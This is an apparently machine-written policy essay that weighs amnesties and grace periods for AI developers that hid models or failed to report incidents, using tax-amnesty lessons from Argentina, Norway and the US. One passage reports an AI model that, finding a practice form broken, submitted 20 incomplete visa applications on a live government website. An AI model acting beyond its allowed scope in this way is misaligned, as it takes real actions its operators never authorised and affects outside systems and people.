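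The most successful amnesty also had the highest maximum penalty, at 15% of the value of the assets, compared with 8% in 2009 and nothing in 2013–15. But since the earlier amnesties, Argentina had promised to join the international system for exchanging bank information, with the first exchanges due by September 2017. In 2016 it also signed agreements with Uruguay, Switzerland and the United States, where Argentines kept much of their hidden money. The tax authority advertised all this widely.

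People also responded to the timetable. The penalty on larger holdings rose from 10% to 15% at the end of December 2016, and most disclosures came that month.

Fear of information exchange can't explain all the disclosures, because Argentines also disclosed foreign property worth 2% of GDP, which the exchange system doesn't cover, and domestic assets worth more than 3%, although domestic enforcement had not changed. Other possible factors include the new government's popularity with wealthy people, its cut to the wealth tax and talk of abolishing it, and its exemption for taxpayers who had already been complying for three years. Londoño-Vélez and Tortarolo think detection was probably the most important factor for foreign assets, but they can't separate its effect from the others. Argentina also had far more to find than most countries, since its residents' offshore wealth had been equivalent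 to 36.5% of GDP.

The improvement lasted several years. In 2019 Argentines declared foreign assets worth 20.7% of GDP, compared with 4.3% in 2015. But the government dropped its plan to abolish the wealth tax in late 2018, and the next government raised the top rate on foreign assets to 2.25%, the highest in three decades. For the richest 0.01% of adults, the effective rate rose eightfold in a year. Some people then moved their tax residence to Uruguay. Those who had come forward in 2016 expecting the tax to disappear had good reason to distrust the next offer, and Argentina announced another amnesty in 2024.

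### Why detection matters more than generosity

Amnesties have worked best when people believed that hiding was about to become much riskier. Argentina's free amnesty revealed little, and Norway's generous terms attracted few people before the treaties. People had to believe the threat, even if it was not yet real. Argentina's information exchange began only in 2018, and officials made little use of the data for years afterwards. A government could probably rely on such a threat only once, because people who kept hiding and were never caught would ignore the next warning.

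In each of these cases, the offer of lower penalties coincided with a crackdown, so the studies can't show how much the offer achieved by itself. In the United States, about 70% of the people who responded didn't use the offer. An amnesty may do more to bring in people who face a serious risk of prosecution than to increase the total number who come forward.

The same point applies to AI. In the running example, complying costs a developer $50 million, while hiding its system has an expected cost of $35 million, or $65 million if detection improves. A full waiver of past penalties will persuade this developer to comply only if it thinks detection is at least 50% likely to improve. If it also expects a second amnesty once detection improves, it can keep hiding and decide later.

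A vague promise of tougher enforcement would probably not be enough. A law that gave inspectors access to every large developer's computing records from a fixed date would be much more convincing, particularly if the government had already hired the inspectors.

### What an AI amnesty would forgive

A brief search found no proposal for an AI amnesty, though one may exist. The closest match it found was GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, which recommends trying out "safe harbor" arrangements to encourage early and candid incident reports. These would protect developers that promptly report future incidents, whereas an amnesty would cover past breaches reported before a deadline.

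An amnesty can forgive only what broke the rules, and so far the rules cover little. GovAI notes that, according to Californian officials, even the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53. If the most serious known incident of the year required no report in California, few firms might use an amnesty for unreported incidents there.

Developers have also been disclosing old incidents without an amnesty. In October 2026, Anthropic revealed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website in May and August. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the model was supposed to fill in a practice form and found the real one when the practice version failed to load. Anthropic itself reported this to the government, along with several other unintended actions. Similar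 disclosures may become routine as developers search their old records, and an amnesty would then forgive firms for incidents they were going to report anyway.

Unreported training runs and hidden in-house models would be better subjects for an amnesty, but they are also harder to bring into view. A firm is less likely to volunteer them because they are valuable and no outside victim can reveal them.

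### Grace periods

When a new law covers in-house models for the first time, firms that already have such models haven't broken any rule, so they don't need an amnesty, though they may need a grace period to comply. Under the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 had until 2 August 2027 to comply.

A provider doesn't have to admit wrongdoing or disclose anything to qualify for this extra time. The delay makes compliance cheaper, which gives firms less reason to hide their systems, but officials may learn little until it ends. A firm can also qualify by rushing a model onto the market just before the cut-off date.

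Legislators could give the extra time only to developers that disclose their models. A developer might get two years to bring an existing in-house model up to the new safety standards only if it registered the model within three months. In the running example, if the delay cut the cost of complying from $50 million to $30 million, registering would be cheaper than hiding even without better detection. Officials would have a list of models almost immediately, though the models might fall short of the standards for two years. That would often be worth accepting for a regulator whose main problem is not knowing which models exist.

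A grace period like this is probably more useful in AI than an amnesty, at least while most of the rules are new. An amnesty makes more sense later, if a law has been in force for several years and officials suspect that firms have been ignoring it.

### Who could apply, and by when

Tax amnesty programmes usually exclude people already under investigation, since officials would have found their assets anyway. The same rule could exclude most of the AI industry, because there are few large developers and several authorities are already investigating or monitoring them. Officials could instead exclude only the systems or incidents under investigation, so that a company being investigated for one break-in could still come forward about an unrelated model.

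The offer should also protect employees who worked on a hidden project, because they might otherwise oppose the company's disclosure or destroy records before it. Employees could also have the right to come forward alone. If the firm lost its chance of leniency when one did, its managers would have to worry that an employee might go first.

The amnesty deadline should fall shortly before the new inspections begin. Hoefer writes that in October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, then asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a reporting process. An amnesty for older incidents could close on the day that process starts, provided a law had by then given the government penalties to waive.

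A few months may be too short for developers to give a full account, since OpenAI expected that searching its records might take that long. The American tax programme handled a similar problem by letting people apply with a letter identifying themselves and their accounts, then submit full records later. A developer could likewise name the model or incident before the deadline and supply the details afterwards. The price of the amnesty could rise in steps, as in Argentina, to discourage developers from waiting until the last day.

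### What a developer would hand over

Participants in the American programme had to supply corrected tax returns for six years and identify the banks and advisers that had helped them. The equivalent for a developer would be a history of the hidden model, covering when and where the firm trained it, how much computing power the training used, what tests showed, what staff used the model for, and which later models it helped to build. The names of cloud providers and chip sellers would help officials find other hidden projects.

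The developer would owe the safety tests and reports it had skipped instead of back taxes. A modest additional payment would reduce the temptation Langenmayr describes. The protection should cover only what the developer disclosed, so that a firm that revealed one model and hid another would still face the full penalty for the second.

AI regulators would find disclosures harder to check than tax offices do. Once a taxpayer has declared an account, the tax office can compare its value from year to year, and a sudden fall needs explaining. Models are harder to track because a firm can surrender one copy and keep another. Checking a disclosure would therefore depend largely on whether old logs still existed. GovAI also recommends specifying which data developers must preserve, but such a rule would help only if it were in place well before the amnesty.

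### What would happen to the system

People who declare a foreign bank account in a tax amnesty keep the money left after tax and penalties, but a developer that reveals a hidden model can't be sure of keeping it. Even if its past violations are forgiven, the firm won't come forward if complying afterwards would be worse for it than hiding, as it probably would be under a ban.

Under a milder law, the government could let developers keep using a disclosed model in-house, under inspectors' watch, during the overdue tests. It should publish the test standards beforehand so that firms could judge their chances. But it shouldn't promise that every disclosed model could stay in use. That promise would be worse than having no amnesty, because officials would need to suspend any model that the tests showed to be dangerous. The firms with the most dangerous models would therefore have the least reason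 to apply.

Firms would also doubt that the terms would last. Argentina's wealth tax rose steeply within three years of the amnesty, and AI law is changing faster. Congress could write the waiver of penalties into a statute so that a later administration couldn't withdraw it alone, but Congress could hardly guarantee that the rules for using the model would stay the same.

### What to leave unforgiven

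Norway's scheme excludes income from crime. An AI amnesty would need similar exclusions, at least for models that a firm had deliberately used to cause harm and for false statements to investigators. A breach that continued after the deadline should also carry the full penalty.

Accidents that injured people are harder to cover in an amnesty. Excluding them would keep the most important incidents hidden, while forgiving them completely would be unfair to the victims. The government could waive the penalty for failing to report the accident but not the liability for causing it. This would attract fewer firms than a complete pardon, but a developer that expected an inspector to find the records might still report the accident to avoid the additional penalty.

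A developer would also have to consider who else could act on the disclosure. Argentina's national government could forgive the taxes and fines it was owed and protect participants from most kinds of prosecution. A large AI developer may have to answer to California, New York, the European Commission and private plaintiffs over the same model. Congress could override the state laws, but it can't waive a European fine. An American amnesty would therefore work best for models never used or sold in Europe, unless the United States and the European Union made the offer jointly.
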